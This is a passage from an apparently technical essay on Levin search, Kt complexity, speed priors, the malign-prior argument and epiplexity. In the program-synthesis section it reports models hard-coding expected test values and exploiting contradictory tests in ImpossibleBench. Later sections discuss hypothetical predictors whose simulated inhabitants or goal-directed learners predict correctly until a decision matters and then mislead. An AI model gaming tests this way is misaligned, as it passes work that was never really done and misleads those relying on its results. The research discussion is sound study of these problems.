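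A language model can also serve as the policy, since it assigns a probability to every piece of text. In *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) treat each written step of reasoning as a move and compare Levin tree search with depth-first search, which follows one line of reasoning to its end before trying another. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on a set of logic problems was 70.4 percent with Levin tree search and 49.0 percent with depth-first search. On the hardest block-stacking problems, the figures were 6.5 and 0 percent, and on sorting short lists both methods reached 47 percent. The guarantee is weaker here because the search considers only the few steps it samples from the model. The guarantee also covers only the time until the first finished answer, which may be wrong.

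When the policy is learned, the score leaves out the size of the network. A network that had memorized the solution to every training puzzle would assign each solution a probability near 1, and therefore a description of almost zero bits. This is the same trick as building a record into the reference machine that is supposed to explain it. The tests above use levels left out of training so that they can detect this kind of memorization.

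### Programs that store the test answers

In *program synthesis*, the automatic writing of programs, a set of tests often replaces a full description of the behavior, and the search stops at the first program that passes them. Suppose the right program has 600 bits and takes 1,024 steps, and every answer is a 32-bit number. A program that hard-codes the expected answers needs 32 bits per test, if we ignore the code that recognizes each test. It is shorter than the right program with 18 tests (576 bits) but longer with 19 (608 bits). If it must also store a 20-bit question for every answer, it is shorter only up to 11 tests.

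Charging for time doesn't help, because looking up an answer is fast. Suppose a lookup takes 20 steps. The table below shows how many tests the hard-coded program can store before the right program beats it.

| Score | Right program | Hard-coded program, n tests | Hard-coded wins up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 600 | 32n | 18 tests |
| Length + log2(steps) | 610 | 32n + 4.3 | 18 tests |
| Length + steps | 1,624 | 32n + 20 | 50 tests |

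If the right program took two million steps, the hard-coded program would have the lower length plus steps even with 62,000 tests. With only one test, Levin search would find the hard-coded program by phase 37, in less than three hours at a billion steps per second, but would not reach the right program until phase 610.

Search guided by a language model can find much longer programs, because the model assigns high probability to ordinary code. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) tested this on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. In a single attempt, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a correct program for 20.75 percent of the tasks, GPT-4.1 for 8 percent, and small open models for 1 to 2.25 percent. Sampling many programs and refining them greatly improved the results, but the gains typically grew only with the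 logarithm of the computing budget. Similarly, each doubling of the budget lets Levin search reach programs one bit longer.

The same guidance makes hard-coding easier. If the tests are in the model's input, the model can copy the expected answers, so each one may take far fewer than 32 bits under its policy. Anthropic reported in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution. Later that year, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so that a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. Leading models often passed, and hiding the tests brought their pass rate close to zero.

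Adding tests works against a program that has to store every answer, because each test makes that program 32 bits longer and leaves the right one unchanged. Charging for length also works, but only once there are enough tests that the stored answers are longer than the rule. Neither measure stops a program that reads the answers from the test file while it runs, because that program stays short however many tests there are. To stop it, the tester has to block access to the file.

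Hidden tests avoid both problems, provided they stay hidden. A program that stores only the visible answers has almost no chance of guessing a new 32-bit answer. A program that is wrong on 5 percent of all questions has about a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 random hidden tests. But if a search tries a million such programs, about 6,000 of them could pass. Once the search uses the hidden tests to choose among candidates, they offer much less protection, and the tester needs new ones.

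### How hard it is to compute Kt

Levin's schedule also computes Kt, up to rounding, whereas no algorithm computes K. To check whether a string x has a Kt of at most s, one runs the phases up to s and sees whether x appears. For a patternless 100-bit string, this takes more than 10^32 steps.

There is good reason to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could compute Kt in polynomial time. Allender, Koucký and colleagues recall an earlier result that if a fast algorithm could recognize the strings whose Kt is at least their own length, small circuits could solve every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, but that alone doesn't rule out small circuits, because a family of circuits may use a different design for every input length.

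In *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, Brandt (2024) points out that algebrization and natural proofs, two well-known obstacles to proofs of this kind, do not apply to the question about Kt. In an announcement of the paper, Brandt (2024) partly answers the question by showing, without relying on any unproved assumption, that no deterministic algorithm decides in linear time whether a string's Kt is below a given limit. This leaves open whether a slower algorithm that is still fast exists, such as one that takes n^2 steps.

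Goldberg and colleagues show that a full proof would follow from an advance in machine learning theory. The advance needed is a deterministic algorithm that learns unknown circuits by querying their outputs and is faster than trying all 2^n inputs by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) proves a lower bound for estimating a variant of Kt in which programs may use both guesses and random bits. The original question was still open when both papers appeared in October 2026.

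What is known about computing time-limited complexity, K^t, depends on the time limit t. Lu and Oliveira report a proof by Shuichi Hirahara that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm computes K^t when t grows faster than every polynomial. They describe the question as open when t is a fixed polynomial. Hu, Lu and Oliveira (2026) write in *Hardness of Computing Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity* that it was also unknown whether estimating K^t is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

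In the fall of 2026, AI companies announced results on several related questions. *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026) reports OpenAI's October claim that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas requires exponential time. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes two proofs of Valiant's conjecture that Anthropic and OpenAI released on November 23. The conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, says that circuits built from additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix. Neither result determines how hard Kt is to compute, because Valiant's conjecture concerns arithmetic circuits, and a faster method for logical formulas is not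 by itself a fast method for Kt.

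## Predicting a sequence: speed priors

Levin search stops when it finds one program that works. To predict the next bit of a sequence, one can instead keep every program that fits the bits so far and combine their weighted forecasts, as Solomonoff's prior M does. But M ignores running time, so it can give a lot of weight to data that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) replaced M with a prior that gives less weight to data that take longer to compute.

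His reason was that whatever produced the data may have had limited time to compute, not that the predictor does. In Serious Science's lecture *Speed Prior*, he points to the files on an ordinary computer. Most took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few took hours, and very few took days. He therefore postulates that the total prior probability of all data that take more than t steps to compute, even by the most efficient method, should be proportional to 1/t.

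Schmidhuber has in mind a method that computes everything at once. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the report from which the paper grew, he imagines a "Great Programmer" who wants to run all possible universes as fast as possible. This programmer would use Levin's schedule of phases but keep every output instead of testing for a solution.

### Charging for length once or twice

Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, assigns to a string x the probability that a random procedure prints a string beginning with x. The procedure first tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the time budget is 2^i steps. The procedure then runs the reference machine, and whenever the machine needs the next bit of its program, a coin toss determines the bit and the budget is cut in half. The halving divides the remaining time equally between the two ways the program could continue.

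For a program p to come up this way, the coin has to produce all of its bits, which has probability 2^−|p|. The program also has to finish. If it needs t(p,x) steps to print x, the initial budget must be about 2^|p| × t(p,x), and the chance of a budget that large is roughly one divided by that number. Multiplying the two probabilities gives, up to a constant factor,

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p,x), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

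Length counts twice because a long program is harder to hit by chance and also gets a smaller share of the time. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that charges for it once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p,x)

Each term is 2^(−(|p| + log₂ t)), so a program's weight depends on the same score that Levin complexity minimizes.

To see the difference, suppose the four programs for the device with 20-bit questions print the whole record of 2^20 bits, one answer after another. The table gives each program's penalty in bits under the three priors, where a penalty of c bits means a weight of 2^−c.

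| Program | Steps for the record | Cost under M | Cost under S_Kt | Cost under S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lookup table | 2^24.3 | 1,048,776 | 1,048,800.3 | 2,097,576.3 |
| B, direct rule | 2^30 | 600 | 630 | 1,230 |
| C, brute-force search | 2^60 | 300 | 360 | 660 |
| D, interpreted rule | 2^36.6 | 550 | 586.6 | 1,136.6 |

C, the slowest program, has the most weight under all three priors. Its lead over B is 300 bits under M, 270 under S_Kt, and 570 under S_Fast, the original speed prior. S_Fast favors C over B even more strongly than M does because it counts length twice, which makes time matter less by comparison. Under S_Fast, a program that is one bit shorter can take four times as long without losing weight, compared with twice as long under S_Kt.

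This matters less to a predictor than to someone who wants to understand the device, because B, C and D all print the same bits and so make the same forecasts. A degenerate explanation harms prediction only if it continues the sequence differently.

### Slow data and slow programs

For S_Kt, the 1/t rule takes a few lines to prove. Consider the strings that no program prints within t steps. Keep only those whose shorter beginnings can all be printed in time, and call this set C_t. Every string that takes too long begins with a member of C_t, so the total weight of the set covers all of them. No member is the beginning of another, and the same holds for the programs that print them. By a standard result, the Kraft inequality, the values 2^−|p| of such programs add up to at most 1. Each of the programs takes more than t steps, so

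Σ S_Kt(x) = Σ Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p,x) ≤ (1/t) Σ Σ 2^(−|p|) ≤ 1/t

where the outer sums run over the strings x in C_t and the inner sums over the programs for x. All the strings that need more than a trillion steps together get at most a trillionth of the weight.

A similar argument shows that only the fastest programs count in the long run. Suppose a program p prints the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps. The programs that need at least g(n) steps to print those bits have a combined weight of at most 1/g(n), while p alone has weight 2^(−|p|)/f(n). The slow programs' weight relative to p's is therefore at most 2^|p| × f(n)/g(n). If g grows faster than f, this bound goes to zero as n increases.

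But a faster program can take a very long time to overtake a shorter one. Suppose a 600-bit program prints n bits in n steps and a 300-bit program needs n^2 steps. The faster program overtakes the shorter one only after 2^300 bits under S_Kt, and after 2^600 under S_Fast. If the shorter program needs 2^n steps instead, the faster one overtakes it after 309 bits under S_Kt and 610 under S_Fast. In practice, these priors remove programs whose running time grows exponentially but hardly affect those whose running time grows much more slowly, such as n^2.

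An interpreter slows a program down by a constant factor, so using one does not make the program's relative weight shrink toward zero as the sequence grows. D's 43.4-bit advantage over B under Kt therefore also holds under S_Kt, where D has about 11 trillion times B's weight at any sequence length.

### How many errors a speed prior makes

Suppose a predictor always guesses the bit that S_Kt makes more likely. When a guess is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of at most one half, so each error at least halves the probability of the whole sequence x. That probability cannot fall below the weight of any program p that prints x. The number of errors is therefore at most |p| + log2 t(p,x) for every such program, and hence at most Kt(x).

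On the device's record of about a million bits, C guarantees at most 360 errors. The same argument gives limits of 300 for M and 660 for S_Fast. The first limit is 60 higher than M's because charging for time adds one to the limit for each doubling of C's running time. If some program computes a sequence in polynomial time, log2 t grows like log n, so both speed priors make at most on the order of log n errors.

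Random sources are harder, because even a predictor who knows the source makes mistakes. Let L be that predictor's expected loss over n bits, where each prediction costs between 0 and 1. Filan and colleagues prove that the expected extra loss of a predictor using S_Kt is at most

2D + 2√(L × D), with D of order log n

This holds for every source whose probabilities are *estimable in polynomial time*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute a distribution whose probabilities never fall below a fixed fraction of the true ones. D is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the first n bits and their probability under S_Kt. If each bit is independently 1 with probability 10 percent, somebody who knows this predicts 0 every time and makes about 100,000 errors over a million bits. If D were 100, predicting with the speed prior instead would add at most about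 6,500 errors.

The proof encodes each possible string x as a program. It assigns x an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is the string's probability μ(x). A decoder reads a number between 0 and 1 bit by bit, and prints x once the bits read so far guarantee that the number lies in x's interval. Specifying an interval of width μ(x) takes about −log2 μ(x) bits, and the decoder and these bits together form a program for x. This program's weight under S_Kt is at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n, and the logarithm of that polynomial makes D grow like log n.

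With S_Fast, the bits that point to the interval count twice, so the same program's weight is only about μ(x)^2 divided by a polynomial. D then also includes the entropy of the source, which is the average number of bits needed to record its output. For a million bits from the source with 10 percent ones, the entropy is about 325,000 in the formula's natural-logarithm units. The formula then allows just over a million extra errors, which is more than the number of bits predicted, so it guarantees nothing.

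S_Fast may still predict random sources well even though the proof fails, but there is a rough reason to worry. If the only effect were to square the probabilities, S_Fast would give a bit with a 90 percent chance a probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or almost 99 percent, which is overconfident. In 2016, Filan and colleagues suspected that S_Fast has no guarantee like S_Kt's for random sources, but they left the question open.

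Goldberg and colleagues describe a 2026 result on predicting random sources efficiently, but it uses a fixed time limit t and does not answer the question about S_Fast. If a fast algorithm could distinguish strings with small K^t from strings with large K, then one could predict the output of any short, fast, randomized program in polynomial time, given enough observations. Matching the whole history at once can take time exponential in its *computational depth*, the gap between its description lengths with and without the time limit. The proof therefore cuts the history into blocks, gives programs the earlier blocks as input that doesn't count toward their length, and requires them to match only the current block. The length of the generating program limits the total depth, so most blocks have little depth. The result rests on a strong assumption, because the existence of such an algorithm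 would also rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which much of cryptography depends on.

### What the predictions take to compute

Unlike M, both speed priors can be computed. The method is to run Levin's phases, add up the weights of the programs that print x, and stop when the programs not yet counted can add too little to matter. After k phases, the uncounted weight is at most 2^−k for S_Fast. For S_Kt, the available bound is only 2/(k+1), because a great many programs slightly longer than k bits could all finish quickly. Getting the uncounted weight below one in a million takes 20 phases, or about 40 million steps, for S_Fast. With the bound for S_Kt, it takes two million phases, each more than twice as long as the one before.

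So although the second charge for length removes S_Fast's guarantee on random sources, it also makes S_Fast much faster to compute. The table gives upper bounds on the time needed to approximate each prior to within any chosen percentage.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| Along a sequence that takes polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
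| Error guarantee without randomness | order log n | order log n |
| Guarantee for random sources | none proved in 2016 | 2D + 2√(L × D) |

S_Fast is faster along an easy sequence because the sequence's own program keeps the total weight high, so the computation can stop early. However, the polynomial contains a constant of about 2^(2|p|), which is 2^1200 for a 600-bit program. Quantum computers would help only somewhat. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives one quantum algorithm for a speed prior with a quadratic speedup and another with an exponential speedup but a cruder approximation. The probabilities are often so small that the error can exceed the result without a great many trials.

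Neither prior has a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every string. Suppose S_Kt had one. We could then build a sequence by using the algorithm at each step to find the more likely next bit, and writing down the other one. For example, if the algorithm gives 0 a probability of 60 percent, we write 1. In a tie, we count the prediction as 0 and write 1. Each bit takes one call to the algorithm and one comparison, so we can compute the first n bits in polynomial time. By the error guarantee, the predictor makes only about log n errors on these bits, but we built the sequence so that it makes n. This contradiction shows that S_Kt has no such algorithm. The proof for S_Fast uses the same sequence.

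This doesn't contradict the polynomial entry in the table, because the sequence built to defeat S_Fast takes more than polynomial time to compute.

The same trick works against any predictor. A source with slightly more time than the predictor can compute whatever the predictor computes and use it to make the predictor fail. A method that succeeds on every sequence in a class therefore cannot itself belong to that class. Sterkenburg concludes more generally that no prediction method can be universal.

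Vladimir Vovk had avoided the problem in 1989 by fixing limits in advance. As Filan and colleagues describe his method, one first chooses how many bits of its program a source may read (a logarithmic number) and how long it may run (a particular polynomial). A single polynomial-time predictor then handles every source within these limits. But choosing n^2 steps gives no guarantee for a source that takes n^3, and the sequence built to defeat the predictor always comes from a polynomial-time source just outside the limits. S_Kt covers every polynomial without a limit chosen in advance, but it takes more than polynomial time to compute. The choice between K^t and Kt involves the same tradeoff.

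### Simulated worlds that steer the predictions

The error guarantees limit how many mistakes a predictor makes but not when it makes them. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this could let other minds exploit M. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument.

Some of M's shortest programs simulate entire worlds and read their output from some spot in them. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these worlds. If they work out their own physics and realize that a short program generates their world, they can infer that anyone elsewhere who predicts with M gives weight to whatever appears at the easily described spots. If they want to influence that person's universe, they can take control of such a spot, simulate the universes in which people use M, and display accurate predictions until an important decision depends on the next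 one, then display whatever serves their goals.

Such a program is a degenerate explanation of a kind that matters only in prediction. It reproduces every observation so far without directly describing their source, but it continues the sequence differently from that source when its predictions matter.

Xu estimates that the program could be very short. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes about 6 bytes in a suitable language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8 more, and an instruction for which cell to read and when might take another 2. Xu estimates 10 to 1,000 bytes for such a world. By comparison, the observations that lead up to an important decision might contain a million bytes.

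A short world still has to compete with programs that model the source directly. Xu thinks it could win because its inhabitants can choose which universes and decisions to target. They can ignore universes whose reference machine makes their own world long to describe, which might leave between one in a million and one in a billion universes. They can also ignore the 999 out of 1,000 decisions that are unimportant. Focusing on the rest improves their odds by a factor of a billion to a trillion, which is equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length. These figures are guesses, as Xu says of several of them.

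One objection is that a program that predicts well and later misleads must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the program needs no extra code for the change, because the change follows from the plans of the simulated world's inhabitants. Another objection is that civilizations with different aims would cancel each other out. That depends on how equal their weights are. Weight falls exponentially with program length, so the simplest world could outweigh all the others.

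Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, recalls a more basic doubt about whether this is an attack at all. If the best available prior assigns some probability to our being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps we should believe it. He has since partly changed his mind.

### Does charging for time remove them?

There is a good case that a speed prior should help. The inhabitants have to evolve, gain control of their world, learn its laws and simulate other universes before they produce any useful predictions, and all of this counts as running time. Xu thinks faster programs might then dominate, unless some world has very fast inhabitants.

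The difficulty is that the charge for computation is small. Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter. If all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, roughly 10^53 kilograms, had computed at this rate since the Big Bang, it would have performed about 4 × 10^121 operations. Under S_Kt or S_Fast, the charge for that many steps is 404 bits, or 51 bytes, which is very little compared with a million bytes of observations.

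Whether 51 bytes are enough depends on which honest program the inhabitants' program is competing with. One that simulates our own universe from the beginning also runs for a very long time, so the charge applies to both programs and only the difference matters. If the inhabitants' detour makes their program a billion times slower, it loses 30 bits, about what they gain at the low end of Xu's estimate. An honest model of just the source and its surroundings would run much faster, but it might be much longer. The charge tips the balance in favor of this model only if it is no more than about 400 bits longer than the inhabitants' program.

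*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that a program may not even need to simulate the aliens, because it could reason abstractly about how likely they are to control the observations. Such reasoning could be both short and fast. A commenter on the post objects that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to know which output they want. The commenter also doubts that a simulated Earth whose observations aliens control could ever get more weight than an Earth that aliens never control. The post doesn't explain how abstract reasoning would arrive at one specific message, which a reply to the commenter would have to do.

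A reviewer of Xu's post argues that the danger requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning power to think about simulators. It doesn't depend on ignoring computation time. The laws of physics may be simple, but they don't specify whose observations the predictor is receiving, and specifying that takes many extra bits. A simulation built around one observer doesn't need those extra bits. If the reviewer is right, the argument applies to speed priors too.

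A fixed limit on running time is more drastic than a logarithmic penalty. In the comments under Wyeth's post, one participant proposes giving equal weight to all programs of some fixed length that finish within T steps. This predictor is computable and keeps an error guarantee relative to every short program that meets the limit. Another participant replies that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because it is so inefficient to compute. The favored hypothesis might then be a general learning algorithm that searches for good predictors and has its own preferences about which to use. The first participant considers this unlikely, since running a predictor through a general learner is almost never the shortest way to specify it. The second thinks that for a moderately complex world, the program for the learner could well be shorter than the program for the world.

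This is the choice between B and C again. A learner that works out the rule contains a method for finding explanations rather than an explanation, and it can be shorter than the rule. The error guarantee doesn't help exclude such a learner, because one with goals could predict correctly for as long as necessary and save its few permitted errors for later. Speed penalties on trained models are a separate subject, but Evan Hubinger makes the related point about those models that a fast program can spend its time searching for slower programs.

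Charging one bit for every step would remove the simulated worlds, as their 4 × 10^121 steps would add that many bits. According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Christiano thinks that neural networks that never reuse a parameter are probably safe from this problem, and in those networks each step of computation needs its own correctly set parameters. But such a charge suits sequence prediction poorly. A table that stores the n bits seen so far and copies them out would be charged about 2n bits, while B, at 1,024 steps per bit, would be charged 600 + 1,024n. The table would have the lower total from the first bit on, though it contains no information about the next one. Charging only for the slowest single bit, as KT does, would keep B viable, but not a much slower rule.

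### A claim about the source

The reason to use a speed prior is a belief that the source had little computing time, and that belief can be wrong. The time penalty in S_Kt clearly doesn't reflect the predictor's own time limit, because the known method for computing S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, far more than any source it is guaranteed to learn. A predictor with little time would do better with Vovk's fixed limits.

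Schmidhuber accepts this and applies the prior to the universe itself. If our universe is a sample from S_Fast, the probability that it will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^−n, unless its early states were harder to compute than later ones. A thousandfold extension would have a chance of at most about 0.1 percent. Events that look random, such as the timing of a neutron's decay, would have to come from a short and fast pseudorandom generator. In the Serious Science lecture, he adds that large-scale, general-purpose quantum computers will not work well because they would require too much computation. This last prediction is testable, but the one about randomness is difficult to refute because, as Schmidhuber concedes, there is no known limit on how long a search for the generator might take.

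The belief about which prior a string comes from also affects when to stop looking for a better explanation. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask whether more time would reveal a shorter program once a string has been compressed as far as possible within some time limit. If the string comes from Solomonoff's prior, the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, on a scale suited to extremely long running times. If it comes from the speed prior, the chance is close to zero from the start, so there is little reason to keep searching. They caution that this is partly an artifact of those running times, and that the drop would be milder with realistic ones.

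We can also calculate how much a mistaken belief about the source weakens the guarantee. For a sequence of a million bits, the time charge raises the limit on S_Kt's errors by 60 if the first n bits take n^3 steps to compute. If they take 2^n steps, it raises the limit by a million, which is one error for every bit, so the guarantee is worthless. M's limit stays at the length of the program in both cases, but no algorithm computes M.

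## Separating structure from noise for an observer with limited time: epiplexity

A speed prior forecasts the next bit, but it doesn't separate the regularities in a record from its accidents. The two-part code, with its separate model and data, is better suited to that. In 1988 Moshe Koppel proposed measuring the structure in a string by its *sophistication*, the length of the model part alone. Elmoznino and colleagues trace the idea back to a measure that Kolmogorov introduced in 1973. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give Koppel's definition in this form:

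soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p halts on every input, and for some data d, U(p, d) = x and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

The tolerance c is how much longer the whole description may be than the shortest one. A string of coin flips has almost no sophistication, because a program that copies its input is a good enough model. An alternating string also has almost none, because its model is tiny.

The halting condition excludes interpreters, as in Vitányi's version, but it no longer does so once the definition includes a time limit. Suppose we replace K(x) with the time-limited complexity K^t(x). An interpreter with a timer can run its input for t steps, print the result if there is one, and otherwise print 0. It always halts, and it never cuts off the program that K^t selects, because that program finishes within t steps by definition. Finzi and colleagues conclude that this version of sophistication is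 at most a constant for every string, provided the tolerance covers the length of the interpreter.

Sophistication without a time limit also has the problem that nobody can point to a highly sophisticated string, even though such strings exist. By Chaitin's theorem, no fixed formal system can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds some constant, typically a few thousand bits. Sophistication can exceed complexity only by a constant, so the same limit applies to it.

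Charles Bennett's *logical depth*, also from 1988, measures time instead of model size. It is roughly the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to print the string. Of the four programs for the device with 20-bit questions, only the brute-force search C is within 100 bits of the shortest, so with that tolerance the depth is 2^40 steps per answer. With a tolerance of 300 bits, the direct rule B also qualifies, and the depth falls to 1,024 steps. Coin flips and alternating strings are both shallow, because their shortest programs print them quickly. Later work showed that as a string's sophistication rises, the running time of its best program grows faster than any computable function. No real observer could therefore ever use that kind of structure.

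### A model that must also give probabilities

In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed a replacement for observers with limited time. It applies to a source X that produces n-bit strings at random, rather than to one string. A model of the source is a program P that can do two things, each within T(n) steps. Given any string x, it returns a probability P(x), and given random bits, it produces strings with exactly those probabilities. The probabilities must add up to 1. The best model P* minimizes

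|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

where E is the average over the source, and the smaller program wins a tie. Since log2 1/P(x) is the number of bits needed to encode x with the model's help, this is the expected length of a two-part code. Its two parts are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log2 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the *epiplexity* of the source (short for "epistemic complexity"), and H_T is its *time-bounded entropy*.

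Suppose the box's loose contact still inverts the lamp on one percent of the settings, but the faulty settings change each time somebody repeats the experiment. With enough time, the best model is the odd-count rule plus an error rate. The epiplexity is then about 200 bits, if our guess for the rule was right, and the time-bounded entropy is about 85,000 bits. When there was only one record, the program that combines the rule with one list of exceptions tied with this split. Now it assigns probability zero to any record with different exceptions, so its expected code length is infinite.

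The interpreter fails because it can't calculate probabilities within the time limit. In an ordinary two-part code, it only has to turn data into a record. Here it also has to calculate a given record's probability, which depends on which inputs would have printed it. The obvious method is to run every program of up to L bits for t steps each, which takes about 2^L × t steps in total. With a limit of 2^40 steps and t = 2^10, this covers only programs of up to about 30 bits, or fewer than four characters of text. Printing the box's million-bit record takes at least 2^20 steps, so the maximum program length falls to about 20 bits. The 200-bit rule is too long to be left in the data, so it has to be part of the model, where its length counts as structure.

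A lookup table can still win. Suppose the data consist of 100 million random questions to the device and its answers, and we measure only the epiplexity of the answers, with the questions given. Each possible question comes up about 95 times, so storing its answer saves far more than it costs. The best of our programs then depends on the total number of steps allowed:

| Steps for all the answers | Best model | Epiplexity in bits |
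|---|---|---|
| 2 billion to 100 billion | A, lookup table | 1,048,776 |
| 100 billion to 1.2 trillion | B, direct rule | 600 |
| more than 1.2 trillion | C, saving the rule after one search | slightly over 300 |

The time-bounded entropy is zero in every row. An observer with very little time finds a million bits of structure in a device whose rule takes 600 bits, and all of that structure is stored answers. An observer with a great deal of time uses brute-force search again, because a limit on total time lets C spread the time for one search over all the questions. Epiplexity is how much information an observer with a given time limit should store to predict the source. This can be much more than the source contains, or less than an observer needs to understand the source.

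As in K^t, all running times below the time limit count as equal. The limit applies only to using the model, so nobody needs to have found P* or be able to find it.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A *one-way function* takes polynomial time to compute but is hard to reverse. Given f(x) for a random x of length n, every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of finding an input with that output, meaning the chance shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every c. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since reversing it means factoring the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

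If they exist, so do *pseudorandom generators*, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. JAX, a machine learning library, generates its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

Suppose such a generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits in about a billion steps. Let g be the length of the generator's program.

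| Measure | Generator's output | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| K^t, with a limit of at least a billion steps | at most 128 + g | about 1,000,000 |
| Kt | at most 158 + g | about 1,000,000 |
| Shannon entropy | at most 128 | 1,000,000 |
| Time-bounded entropy | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity | a small constant | a small constant |

K^t and Kt are small because a short, fast program for the string exists. An observer who sees only the output can't find that program, so the string looks like a million bits of noise to this observer.

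The generator samples well, but it doesn't meet the definition of a model, which must also return P(x). That would mean finding out whether any seed produces x, and there are 2^128 seeds to try. The result also depends on the seed being random. If the source produced the same pseudorandom string every time, a program with the seed built in would predict it perfectly. The epiplexity would then be at most about 128 + g, and the time-bounded entropy would be close to zero.

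Theorem 9 of Finzi and colleagues makes the contrast precise. For a generator that stretches k bits to n, where n is polynomial in k and no polynomial-time test has an advantage above ε,

n − 2 − nε < H_Poly ≤ n + c and S_Poly ≤ c + nε

Here "Poly" means that the model may run for any polynomial amount of time. The security must hold even against tests that use extra stored information for each input length, because a model is itself a stored program.

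The proof turns any model that encodes the generator's outputs in fewer than n bits into a test, which a string passes if the model saves at least s bits on it. At most 2^(n−s) strings can have a probability of 2^−(n−s) or more, so coin flips pass with a probability of at most 2^−s. The generator's outputs pass with a probability of at most 2^−s + ε. Adding this up over all s from 1 to n gives an expected saving of at most 1 + nε bits. With n at a million and ε at one in a trillion, no fast model saves much more than one bit on average. The uniform distribution already gives a total of n + c bits, so the model part of the shortest total can be at most about c + 1 bits.

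Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if the time-limited complexity K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. This holds for any polynomial limit t(n) of at least (1 + δ)n steps, where δ is a positive constant. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial p, every fast randomized algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings. They later proved a similar equivalence for Kt.

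The hardness of K^t gives a one-way function that takes a length and a program of that length, and outputs the length and whatever the program prints in t steps. Anyone who could invert this function could compute K^t(x) by trying lengths in increasing order until they found a program that prints x. In the other direction, a pseudorandom generator's outputs have low K^t while almost all strings have high K^t, so an algorithm for K^t would distinguish the outputs from random strings. The full proof needs a specially built generator, because an algorithm that is right on most strings might be wrong on the few that the generator produces.

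This also supports the argument against the interpreter, because a fast general method for finding the short programs behind a record, without trying every candidate, would break every one-way function.

### How much epiplexity can we prove?

The generator has low epiplexity, but epiplexity can also grow without limit if there are one-way functions that resist the same kind of attackers with stored information. Theorem 10 shows that, under this assumption, some sequence of sources X_n has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n.

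The proof uses a family of functions F_K, each determined by a secret key K of m bits, that fast algorithms can't distinguish from random functions. Each key defines a source that outputs a random x followed by F_K(x). A model that stores the key predicts F_K(x) perfectly from x. A shorter program might do nearly as well for a few keys, but if it worked for many, it could be used to distinguish the family from random functions. There are only about 2m programs of up to log2 m bits, too few to cover all the keys, so the best model for at least one key must be longer than log2 m bits.

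This guarantee is very weak. In the proof, n is about 5m, so log2 m is about 18 for strings of a million bits. Finzi and colleagues concede that logarithmic growth allows only a modest amount of structure, far less than they measure in natural data. The proof also doesn't identify the key.

The result is weak partly because the proof assumes only that an attacker's advantage is negligible. If the advantage were at most 2^(−√m), the same count would cover programs of up to about √m bits, or roughly 445 bits in this example, which is still tiny compared with a language model. No theorem shows that English text has high epiplexity, and the evidence that it does comes entirely from trained networks.

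### Estimating it from a training run

Searching all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models. Because storing every weight would exaggerate the description length of a network that has learned little, they describe the training run that produces the weights, in one of two ways.

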